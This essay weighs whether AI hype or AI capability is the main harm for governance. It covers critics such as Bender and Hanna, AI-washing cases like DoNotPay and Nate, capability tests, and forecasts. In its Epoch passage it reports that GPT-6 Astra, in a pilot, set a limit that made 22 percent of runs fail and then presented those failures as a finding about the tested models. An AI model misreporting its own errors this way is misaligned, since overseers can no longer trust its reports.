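# Is AI Hype, Rather Than AI Capability, the Main Harm Governance Should Address?

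## The claim that hype is the main harm

AI hype is promotion of artificial intelligence that presses people to buy, invest or adopt. Complaints about it are as old as the field. Since about 2021, a group of linguists, sociologists and computer scientists has gone further, arguing that most of the harm done in AI's name comes from hype and that regulators should deal with that harm before anything AI might do later. Their opponents include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and researchers who study existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These opponents hold that AI's capability (what a system can do when tested, whoever is selling it) is real and growing, and that governments underrate it. Much of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and form the core of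 products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The best-known statement of the claim is Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025). Bender is a linguistics professor at the University of Washington who co-wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Hanna is a sociologist who worked on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", founded DAIR after leaving Google in a dispute over the paper.

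The book grew out of a podcast. In April 2022 Bender and Hanna were debating in a group chat with Gebru and the researcher Margaret Mitchell how to answer long pieces of AI hype. Mitchell suggested imitating *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters heckle bad science fiction films. That August Bender and Hanna livestreamed a takedown of a sixty-minute blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They had planned a one-hour stream but needed three hours to finish, and they kept streaming after that. The streams became the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* in spring 2023, as they told Justin Hendrix in *Taking on the AI Con* (2025). The show reached its 89th episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), in November 2026.

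### The argument, step by step

Bender and Hanna define hype as "the aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology, or technique" that you must buy or invest in as early as possible or miss out. The definition combines exaggeration and urgency, but one can occur without the other, since a salesman can rush a customer with a true claim. They add that AI hype also has a cultural role that other tech marketing lacks, because it ties a commercial goal to a popular fantasy of sentient machines.

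Their argument starts with the term "AI", which they call a marketing term for at least five different kinds of automation: making consequential decisions (setting bail, screening résumés), classifying inputs such as faces, recommending products or posts, transcribing and translating, and generating text or images. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this broad use of the term to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where John McCarthy needed a single label for several research problems that would appeal to a funder. She writes that the label now covers separate, purpose-built systems for predicting protein structures, playing chess and matching faces, and that the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. That is a fair description of most of her list, but it fits large language models less well. A single model can translate,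 write code and answer questions, so some of its apparent generality comes from the system rather than the label.

The argument then moves from the name to misplaced trust. On this account, people who believe that the same "intelligence" runs their photo software and a fluent chatbot become more willing to let a machine decide who gets social benefits. An early example of misplaced trust is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions. Its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed at how quickly people attributed agency to it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a modern mechanism called "glosslighting", in which a researcher or company uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefits from its everyday associations, and retreats to the technical sense when someone objects. One of its examples is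 a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate text before its answer. That paper leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, but its title says the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues argue that glosslighting can work without anyone intending to deceive, because the incentives reward it anyway. Their analysis is philosophical, so it explains how the vocabulary could mislead but not how often it does.

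Employers and governments who believe the hype also replace workers and services with something worse. Hanna told Hendrix that AI will not take your job but will make it "shittier", because staff have to babysit chatbots, or lose their jobs and come back as gig workers. She cited a Danish study of about 25,000 workers that, by her account, found either no real productivity gains or gains that were offset by new tasks the tools created. She also pointed to California, where officials planned to use a tool bought by two nonprofits to speed up building permits after the Los Angeles fires.

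Bender's remarks in the same interview raise a difficulty for this step. She had expected DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to present automation as fairer and more objective. Instead, she saw people "deliberately trying not to provide services" who barely made that argument. If she is right, hype was at most an excuse there, and officials who want to cut a service can do so without a chatbot.

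In most of the cases of injury that Bender and Hanna describe, someone oversold a system, people relied on what they had heard, and they or others got hurt. The cases include wrongful arrests after face matching and a lawyer whom a court fined for citing invented precedents. Bender and Hanna admit that other stories do not fit this pattern, and say the harm in those is largely diffuse or undocumented. They do not condemn the whole technology, and they consider spell-checkers and software that points radiologists to the suspicious part of a scan to be well-scoped tools worth having.

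Finally, Bender and Hanna argue that talk of doom hides all this. Their book opens on 6 December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, began the eighth of his forums on AI by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity. The guests included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Estimates ran from 0 to 90 percent. One participant told Axios, in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), that it was "kind of surreal" and that some people declined to answer. Bender and Hanna argue that the number only looks like a measurement. In their view, it flatters the people in the room, who can imagine themselves saving humanity, and makes the builders of the technology seem powerful while people overlook the harm it does every day.

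The documents from that day are less sensational than the scene. Schumer had set aside this forum, one of nine, for long-term risks. In his opening statement (2023), he asked for discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and described AI as less inherently dangerous than nuclear power in most applications. In his closing statement (2023), he named both immediate and long-term risks. Not everyone raising the alarm was selling AI. Malo Bourgon, who runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his *Written statement* (2023) to the forum that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems. The scene shows that senators spent a morning on existential risk, but one anecdote cannot settle whether present harms lost any attention as a result (the distraction hypothesis).

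### TESCREAL, and a reply

Bender and Hanna think the doom talk is useful to industry. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and offer an account of its origins. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, they coined that acronym in 2023 for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The seven roughly share an interest in technology that could remake or surpass human beings, and in the very long future. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything so far, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement and that its members use the language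 of safety to evade accountability. Separately from this history, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety.

*Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) restates the thesis and adds that fear of apocalypse has spurred believers to try to build AGI first, rather than stopping them. Gebru made the same point to Gil Duran in *The real danger of AI* (2026), where she described a coded message: if we, the good guys, control the machine god, you get utopia, and if you do not let us, you get the apocalypse.

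Ozy Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, but misleading when Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Gebru and Torres apply it both to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AI to wipe out humanity, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay leads to deaths. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about whether AI might drive us extinct within 30 years, and that people who don't believe this worry more about climate change than about AI. This seems to answer the argument from genealogy, since the origins of a forecast cannot show that it is wrong. It does not answer the engineering argument, although evaluators can test a particular model for particular dangerous abilities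 without first agreeing on what AGI means.

### What the critics want done

Bender's first remedy, which she set out for Hendrix, is a set of questions that anyone can ask without knowing how a system works. The first step is to stop calling the product AI and ask what it automates, what goes in, what comes out, and whether anyone could sensibly get from one to the other. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face does not contain enough to identify a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category. If the product passes that test, the next questions are whose labour went into it, whether its training data resemble the situation where it would be used, and whether anyone has evaluated it for that use. The last questions are who benefits, who might be harmed, and what recourse they would have. She says that if the answers are unavailable,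 that is a strong reason to refuse.

Rachael Mulvihill (2026), in *CBR: The AI Con*, summarises three principles for lawmakers from the book's last chapter: enforce existing laws with no exemption for AI, draw bright lines around unacceptable uses, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. The third would reverse the usual burden of proof.

The programme also covers labour and data rights. Hanna's main example is the Writers Guild of America, which struck for 148 days in 2023. She also lists other unions with contract terms on generative AI, and points to workers who have used European and Californian privacy law against workplace surveillance. Bender calls laws that protect the right to organise "a really important kind of AI regulation". Hanna has since used stronger language, telling Kelly Hayes in *AI Is Class Warfare* (2026) that employers use AI as "a cudgel against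 the working class".

Another proposed response is to refuse to use AI. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use it in their teaching and scholarship, and the book encourages readers to mock friends who post AI-generated art.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, shares most of these aims but starts from a concern about power. In its report *Artificial Power*, its researchers warn that, beyond dominating markets, technology magnates are using AI to justify rewriting social and economic foundations, from how the federal government handles citizens' data to the energy supply. In a chapter on what they call the AGI mythology, they say the supposed race to AGI gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while present systems affect their citizens. In the title of their roadmap, they urge readers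 to make AI a fight about power, not progress.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender worried in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) that the new capital would buy influence over officials and steer regulation toward hypothetical dangers. She said regulators should attend to "the real harms", and named harms to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. Several of these can occur without anyone making a false claim; a data centre's power use, for example, does not depend on how well its model works.

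### Three things "hype" can mean

Between 2021 and 2026, the debate moved from what language models are towards the economic interests behind AI. In 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" disputed what language models are, and the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims. The livestreams that Bender and Hanna began in 2022 challenged individual claims and their footnotes. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, Gebru and Torres coined TESCREAL, and in December senators heard about existential risk at Schumer's forum. *The AI Con* brought the case against hype together in 2025. By that December, Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) was presenting hype as a structural part of an economy dominated by venture capital. In April 2026 *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*,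 by Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, described AI as a project through which funders and developers sustain networks of power and wealth. Some of the critics now criticise one another. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, calls labelling AI a con or a bubble "dangerously inadequate", and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public panic about "AI" as a single thing helps the companies that feed that panic.

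Three different complaints have been travelling under one word, and evidence that would sink one of them can leave the others afloat.

**Hype harms people because it is false.** A vendor overstates what a product can do, and people who believe the vendor get hurt. Most of Bender and Hanna's cases fit this pattern, which public education, disclosure and the enforcement of existing law against false claims can all address. Extensive damage from systems that perform as their sellers promised would count against the view that false claims are the *main* harm. For example, an accurate face-matching tool still lets the police track a crowd, and a model that writes good code may put a programmer out of work. Measured capability matters a great deal here, because each claim that a system turns out to meet is one fewer false claim.

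**Hype does harm by creating urgency.** Bender and Hanna describe managers warned that competitors will "eat your lunch", teachers warned that their students will be unprepared, and programmers warned that they will miss deadlines. These warnings might even be accurate, but harm comes when a hospital or school district buys a product before anyone has checked that it works for its own patients or pupils. The natural remedy is to delay use until the product is proven safe. This version of the claim would be weaker if institutions that adopted early did no worse than those that waited, or if waiting also harmed people, such as patients whose illness a working tool would have caught. Evidence that AI is spreading slowly into ordinary use would also count against it, because that would mean hype is rushing few people into adoption.

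**Hype is harmful because it entrenches the AI industry, whether or not its claims are true.** In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (October 2026), Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green argue that hype is a problem because it facilitates "AI entrenchment", in which the AI industry gathers power and resources, its products spread rapidly across sectors, and the public has no democratic say over where the technology goes. They decline to assess whether the claims made in hype are scientifically valid, and they reject literacy as the remedy. They instead propose contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote hype and building collective power to pursue other courses for AI.

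It is harder to say what would refute the entrenchment version, which is a weakness. Showing that AI works would not refute it, because the claim is about what the promotion accomplishes. Contrary evidence might show that the companies' power comes from chips, capital and customers who are getting what they paid for, and would have grown about as fast with quieter marketing. It would also count against this version if warnings of catastrophe led to laws that bound the companies against their wishes, since talk that critics class as hype would then have reduced the industry's power. This version also implies that the main harm is the concentration of power rather than hype, which is only one means to it. A product that works may entrench its maker faster than one that fails. A regulator who accepts this version has less use for truth-in-advertising cases than for competition law, stronger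 unions and local votes on data centres.

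## Products and shares sold on false claims about AI

AI washing means making false or unsupported claims to customers or investors about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. The case against hype is strongest here because an investigator can compare the claim with the product. AI washing is already illegal in the United States under laws that long predate these products.

### What the law requires

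The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To show that an advertisement is deceptive, the agency determines what it would lead a reasonable customer to believe, whether that belief is true, and whether it would affect the decision to buy. The agency also considers what evidence the seller had when it made the claim. A company that advertises 98 percent accuracy without any testing breaks the law even if a later test confirms the figure.

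Unfairness is a separate charge that does not require a lie. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* restates the test, under which a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbid false or misleading statements to investors about facts that matter to someone buying shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues in civil court, and the Justice Department can prosecute people who mislead investors on purpose. Unlike advertisers, companies making claims to investors are not formally required to have evidence beforehand, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), advises them to have a reasonable basis for their AI claims before they raise money. The SEC imposed its first penalties for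 AI-washing in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser that said its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Neither company admitted the SEC's findings.

### DoNotPay and Nate

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", a chatbot it presented as an adequate substitute for a human lawyer. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC charged that the chatbot did not live up to this claim, and that the company had not tested whether it drafted documents and gave advice at a lawyer's level or hired lawyers to check its legal features. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars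 the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

Under that last condition, DoNotPay could lawfully make the same claim if it rebuilt its service on a current model, tested it against lawyers and got good results. This seems a sensible way to regulate a technology that keeps improving, since a slogan that is AI washing one year can be accurate a few years later.

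Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any retail site "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told people the figures were a trade secret. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government also alleges that he claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 percent and had investors' orders moved to the front of the queue so that the app would look seamless.

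Prosecutors put the money raised at more than $40 million, and the SEC, in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), at over $42 million. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. The SEC also wants repayment, civil penalties and a ban on his running a company. He pleaded not guilty, and the government's account remains an allegation until there is a verdict. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement, with a status conference set for 5 November. In another case, the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison after the company told investors that its AI had screened hundreds of millions of rows of data for fraud. According to the SEC, it had analysed no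 actual data.

Nate's shoppers presumably received what they bought, but its investors lost money. The acting US attorney, Matthew Podolsky, said that this kind of deception also "diverts capital from legitimate startups" and makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave the Senate a similar reason in April 2026, describing the agency's cases as a way to encourage growth in the AI market. These officials punish false claims partly for the industry's sake. If honest advertising makes AI easier to sell, it may add to the entrenchment that some critics fear.

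### Whether the FTC has retreated

The FTC launched Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases (Benesch, *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration*, 2025). Three were against companies that used the AI label to sell promises of passive income from online shops, and a fourth was against DoNotPay. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. The FTC's complaint was about what users might do with those reviews, and Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering the feature.

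In December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set that order aside. The Commission noted that it had not alleged in its original complaint that anyone had published a false review, and that drafting a review has honest uses. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable under the same theory. The Commission also cited the Trump administration's instruction, in its AI Action Plan, to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

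Law firms disagree about what this means. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the FTC as taking a narrower course. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that scrutiny has intensified and that the FTC brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025 alone. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts only thirteen from 2024 to May 2026, so the two firms must be using different definitions. The FTC's own documents mostly settle the disagreement. In the Rytr order itself, the Commission promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", with DoNotPay as its example. Some of its settlements and judgments since April 2025 show that it has kept that promise.

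| Seller | Claim | The FTC's account | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accessiBe (April 2025) | AI tools make a website meet accessibility guidelines | The company misrepresented what the tools could do | $1 million settlement | Skadden |
| Click Profit (August 2025) | An AI-powered online shop earns thousands of dollars a month | A fifth of customers earned nothing after hosting fees | Over $20 million in judgments | Benesch |
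| Workado (August 2025) | Its AI-detection software is 98% accurate | The software was 53% accurate | No payment; accuracy claims need evidence | Benesch |
| Air AI (March 2026) | Buyers are likely to make substantial earnings, with a refund guarantee | Both claims were false | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; $50,000 to pay | FTC |
| Cox Media Group and two partners (August 2026) | AI listens to conversations through smart devices to target advertisements | The firms resold email lists at a markup | $930,000 | FTC |

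The FTC has therefore stopped pursuing one toolmaker for what its customers might do, but it still pursues sellers who lie about their tools. Skadden and Fleischaker are each right about one of these practices. A policy statement the agency proposed in 2026 makes a similar distinction. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, a chatbot's ordinary wrong answers would not count as deception, but a company that understated how often they occur could still be liable. A regulator can be strict about false claims and still oppose most other rules for AI. When the FTC announced the proposal, it also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws, and it named Colorado's.

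The sums are small, and the money often cannot be recovered, as with Air AI. DLA Piper points out that when a company has violated only the FTC Act and does not settle, the FTC has to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court before it can get money. None of the companies in the table is a frontier developer. The FTC opened an inquiry into Alphabet, Meta, Snap and OpenAI in September 2025, but it concerns the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. The cases so far have punished minor sellers and have not tested the grand claims by large companies that Bender and Hanna often mock.

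### Predictive and generative AI

Some products fail even though the seller has evidence. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person so that an institution can act on the forecast, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They think predictive AI often fails and may never work well for many uses, such as forecasting who will commit a crime. People's lives depend on chance and on facts that no database contains, and a model that works for one population may not work for another. They consider generative AI useful, but immature and oversold.

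A sepsis warning tool sold by Epic, a maker of hospital records software, performed worse in outside researchers' tests than in the company's own. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the tool scored patients by how likely they were to develop it. Such tools are usually judged by the chance that they score a patient who gets sepsis above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic reported figures from 0.76 to 0.83. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 among patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

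Epic, unlike DoNotPay, had tested its product. But a hospital could not use a figure from elsewhere, even a truthful one, to determine how well the tool would work on its own patients. The case therefore fits the complaint about urgency better than the one about falsehood.

The distinction is a rough guide to risk, but it doesn't establish whether a particular claim is true. DoNotPay's product was generative, and narrow predictions can work well.

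### Which harms a rule against false claims would reach

Bender and Hanna write that they would not be surprised if some technology sold as AI were just "a fancy wrapper around some spreadsheets". If the indictment is right, Nate sold the work of a call centre as AI. A rule against false claims easily covers such cases, but it is harder to apply to the examples that open Bender and Hanna's book.

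Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 for a theft another man had committed. A facial recognition search of 49 million photos had matched his driver's licence photo to a frame of surveillance video. The detectives did not acknowledge the mistake until Williams held the printed frame next to his face. If a vendor had exaggerated the software's accuracy to the police, the law on false claims could apply, since it does not protect only private consumers. But an honest vendor would not have solved the problem. If a system wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of 49 million photos would still return about 49 wrong people, even if its maker disclosed the error rate.

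The police had a warning, too. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the document that gave them the match described it as only an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest. They needed a rule about what they could do with a match, and Detroit adopted one in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

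Apps that "undress" people in photographs do harm because they work. A student who uses one to make a fake nude of a classmate gets what the seller advertised. More accurate advertising would not help the classmate, who never bought anything. The FTC might charge the seller with unfairness, since the victim cannot avoid the injury and the app has far less legitimate use than Rytr's writing assistant, but that charge would concern the product, not its marketing. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Skadden, Ferguson told Congress that the FTC would enforce the Act. It is aimed at people who publish the images and platforms that host them, so selling the app can remain legal.

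The service sold in the Cox Media Group case would have been worse for the public if the false claim about it had been true. The companies said that "Active Listening" picked up conversations in people's homes, with consent. It picked up no conversations, and the small businesses that bought it were cheated. The FTC noted that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's voices without adequate consent would itself have broken the law.

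### Whether AI shares are a bubble

Ed Zitron, a publicist who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, thinks the largest deception concerns money. In *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble*, from July 2025, he calculated that by the end of that year Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would have spent over $560 billion in two years to earn about $35 billion from AI. He argues that the companies selling generative AI can't make a profit because it costs too much to run, and that the boom depends on a handful of firms continuing to buy Nvidia's chips.

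Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November. The Next Web reported that this left it about 12 percent below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending, and also to the Democrats' midterm victory, which might slow data centre construction. Because the causes were mixed, the fall is weak evidence about whether the models work.

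Revenue has grown much faster than Zitron's figures would suggest. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That quarter's revenue is nearly half of Zitron's two-year total for five much larger companies. His argument about costs has held up better. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, so its revenue will have to keep growing for a long time.

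Shares can be overpriced even if the technology is as capable as its makers say. A share price depends on expected profits, and a useful system may not produce them. Competitors may sell something nearly as good for less, so that customers keep most of the benefit, or a company may build more data centres than it can fill. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value when the dot-com bubble burst, but online shopping kept growing. Neither high prices for AI shares nor a crash would therefore prove whether the claimed capabilities are real.

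A crash would not prove fraud either, because an honest forecast that turns out wrong is generally legal. Anthropic disclosed both its loss and its commitments, so its shareholders could lose far more than Nate's investors did without anyone having lied to them.

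## What tests of AI capability show

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Critics of AI hype have relied on that argument since. If it also shows that language models can't do useful work, most of the industry's claims can be rejected without testing any products.

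### The octopus

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. Because training text contains only form, they think a model cannot learn meaning from it.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, it cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. A year later, "Stochastic Parrots" applied the argument to large language models,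 describing them as stitching together likely sequences of words whose meaning readers supply.

People write about the world, so the patterns in their writing reflect how the world is arranged, and a system that predicts text well may have to recover some of that arrangement. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright points out that models start training with nothing like a dictionary and end up with a subtle system for representing what words mean. Kenneth Li and colleagues found experimental support in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small model on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Othello is a simpler case than the real world because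 its moves describe the board completely, while written text describes the world only in part. Still, the experiment showed that the model had learned more than which moves tend to follow which.

The argument also fits current systems less well than it fitted those of 2020. Bender and Koller also give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and let them run the programs they write and learn from the results.

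Even if Bender is right about meaning, the models could still be capable, just as a pocket calculator divides correctly without understanding numbers. The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that the system will be no help in an unfamiliar situation. When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, its answers were useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, though philosophers can still disagree about whether they understand it. Employers and regulators need to know how often the answers are good enough, which they can find out by testing.

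### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is probably the most useful test for this purpose, because its tasks are jobs that clients paid for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its summary *Remote Labor Index* that the test includes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or on average about 25 hours and just under $600 each.

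An AI agent gets a client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a generous set-up in which the agent has up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs.

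When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5 percent, or six of the 240 projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. It also reported about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those two scores are in line with the public leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, which helped create the index.

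In one failed project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed block. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25 percent. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and agents still operate such software badly.

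If an employer gave 100 projects like these to Fable 5.2, about 41 of the results would be at least as good as a professional's work and 59 would not. If the employer had already dismissed the staff, nobody would be left to identify those 59 and redo them. The employer also could not use a project's size to predict whether the agent would fail, because the agents' success rate does not drop on projects that take people longer. Agents can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music.

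An employer who keeps the staff to redo the AI's failures does better. At the index's average price, professionals would charge about $58,000 for the 100 projects. If each AI attempt costs $150, the limit the Center set for Fable 5, the attempts cost $15,000 and having people redo the failures costs about $34,000. That saves roughly $9,000, or $90 a project, before the cost of checking the AI's work. At the professionals' average rate of about $23 an hour, the employer still saves money if checking takes less than four hours per project. A year earlier, the same plan would have lost money even if each attempt had cost $50 and checking had been free. These figures are rough because they count a failed attempt as worthless and all projects as equally valuable. But they show that AI can be worth buying even when it is a bad replacement for the people who use it, and that an employer can profit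 even if staff end up babysitting chatbots, as Hanna complains.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the models by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which kept 22 percent of the runs from returning an answer, and then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the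 employee standard in a later round.

### A proof that a computer can check

Some evidence of AI capability does not depend on anyone's judgement, including the seller's. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ steps, so each added variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. Computer scientists relied on it to show that many other problems are hard.

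On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic also posted a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

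A reader who distrusts both companies can check the result by running the Lean file. The result is also hard to explain as recombined training text, since nobody had written down an answer and much of the field had built on the opposite assumption.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a system can use a proof checker to find out right away whether an attempt has worked, and no such program can check whether a client will like a ring. The proof shows that AI can do original and very difficult work, but a buyer can't infer from it that the same company's agent will finish an ordinary commission.

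### Forecasts

Leaders of AI companies have long complained that people underrate AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both AI's potential benefits and its risks. He and his competitors profit when others believe this, so it is useful that someone has checked their forecasts against events.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of predictions about AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey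 of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI did this in September 2026.

Company leaders were the main group that overestimated AI progress, though only slightly. Todd thinks that anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have been about right. In March 2025, for example, Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That was too early for the software industry as a whole, but by May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, reported that most people he met at frontier labs coded entirely through AI.

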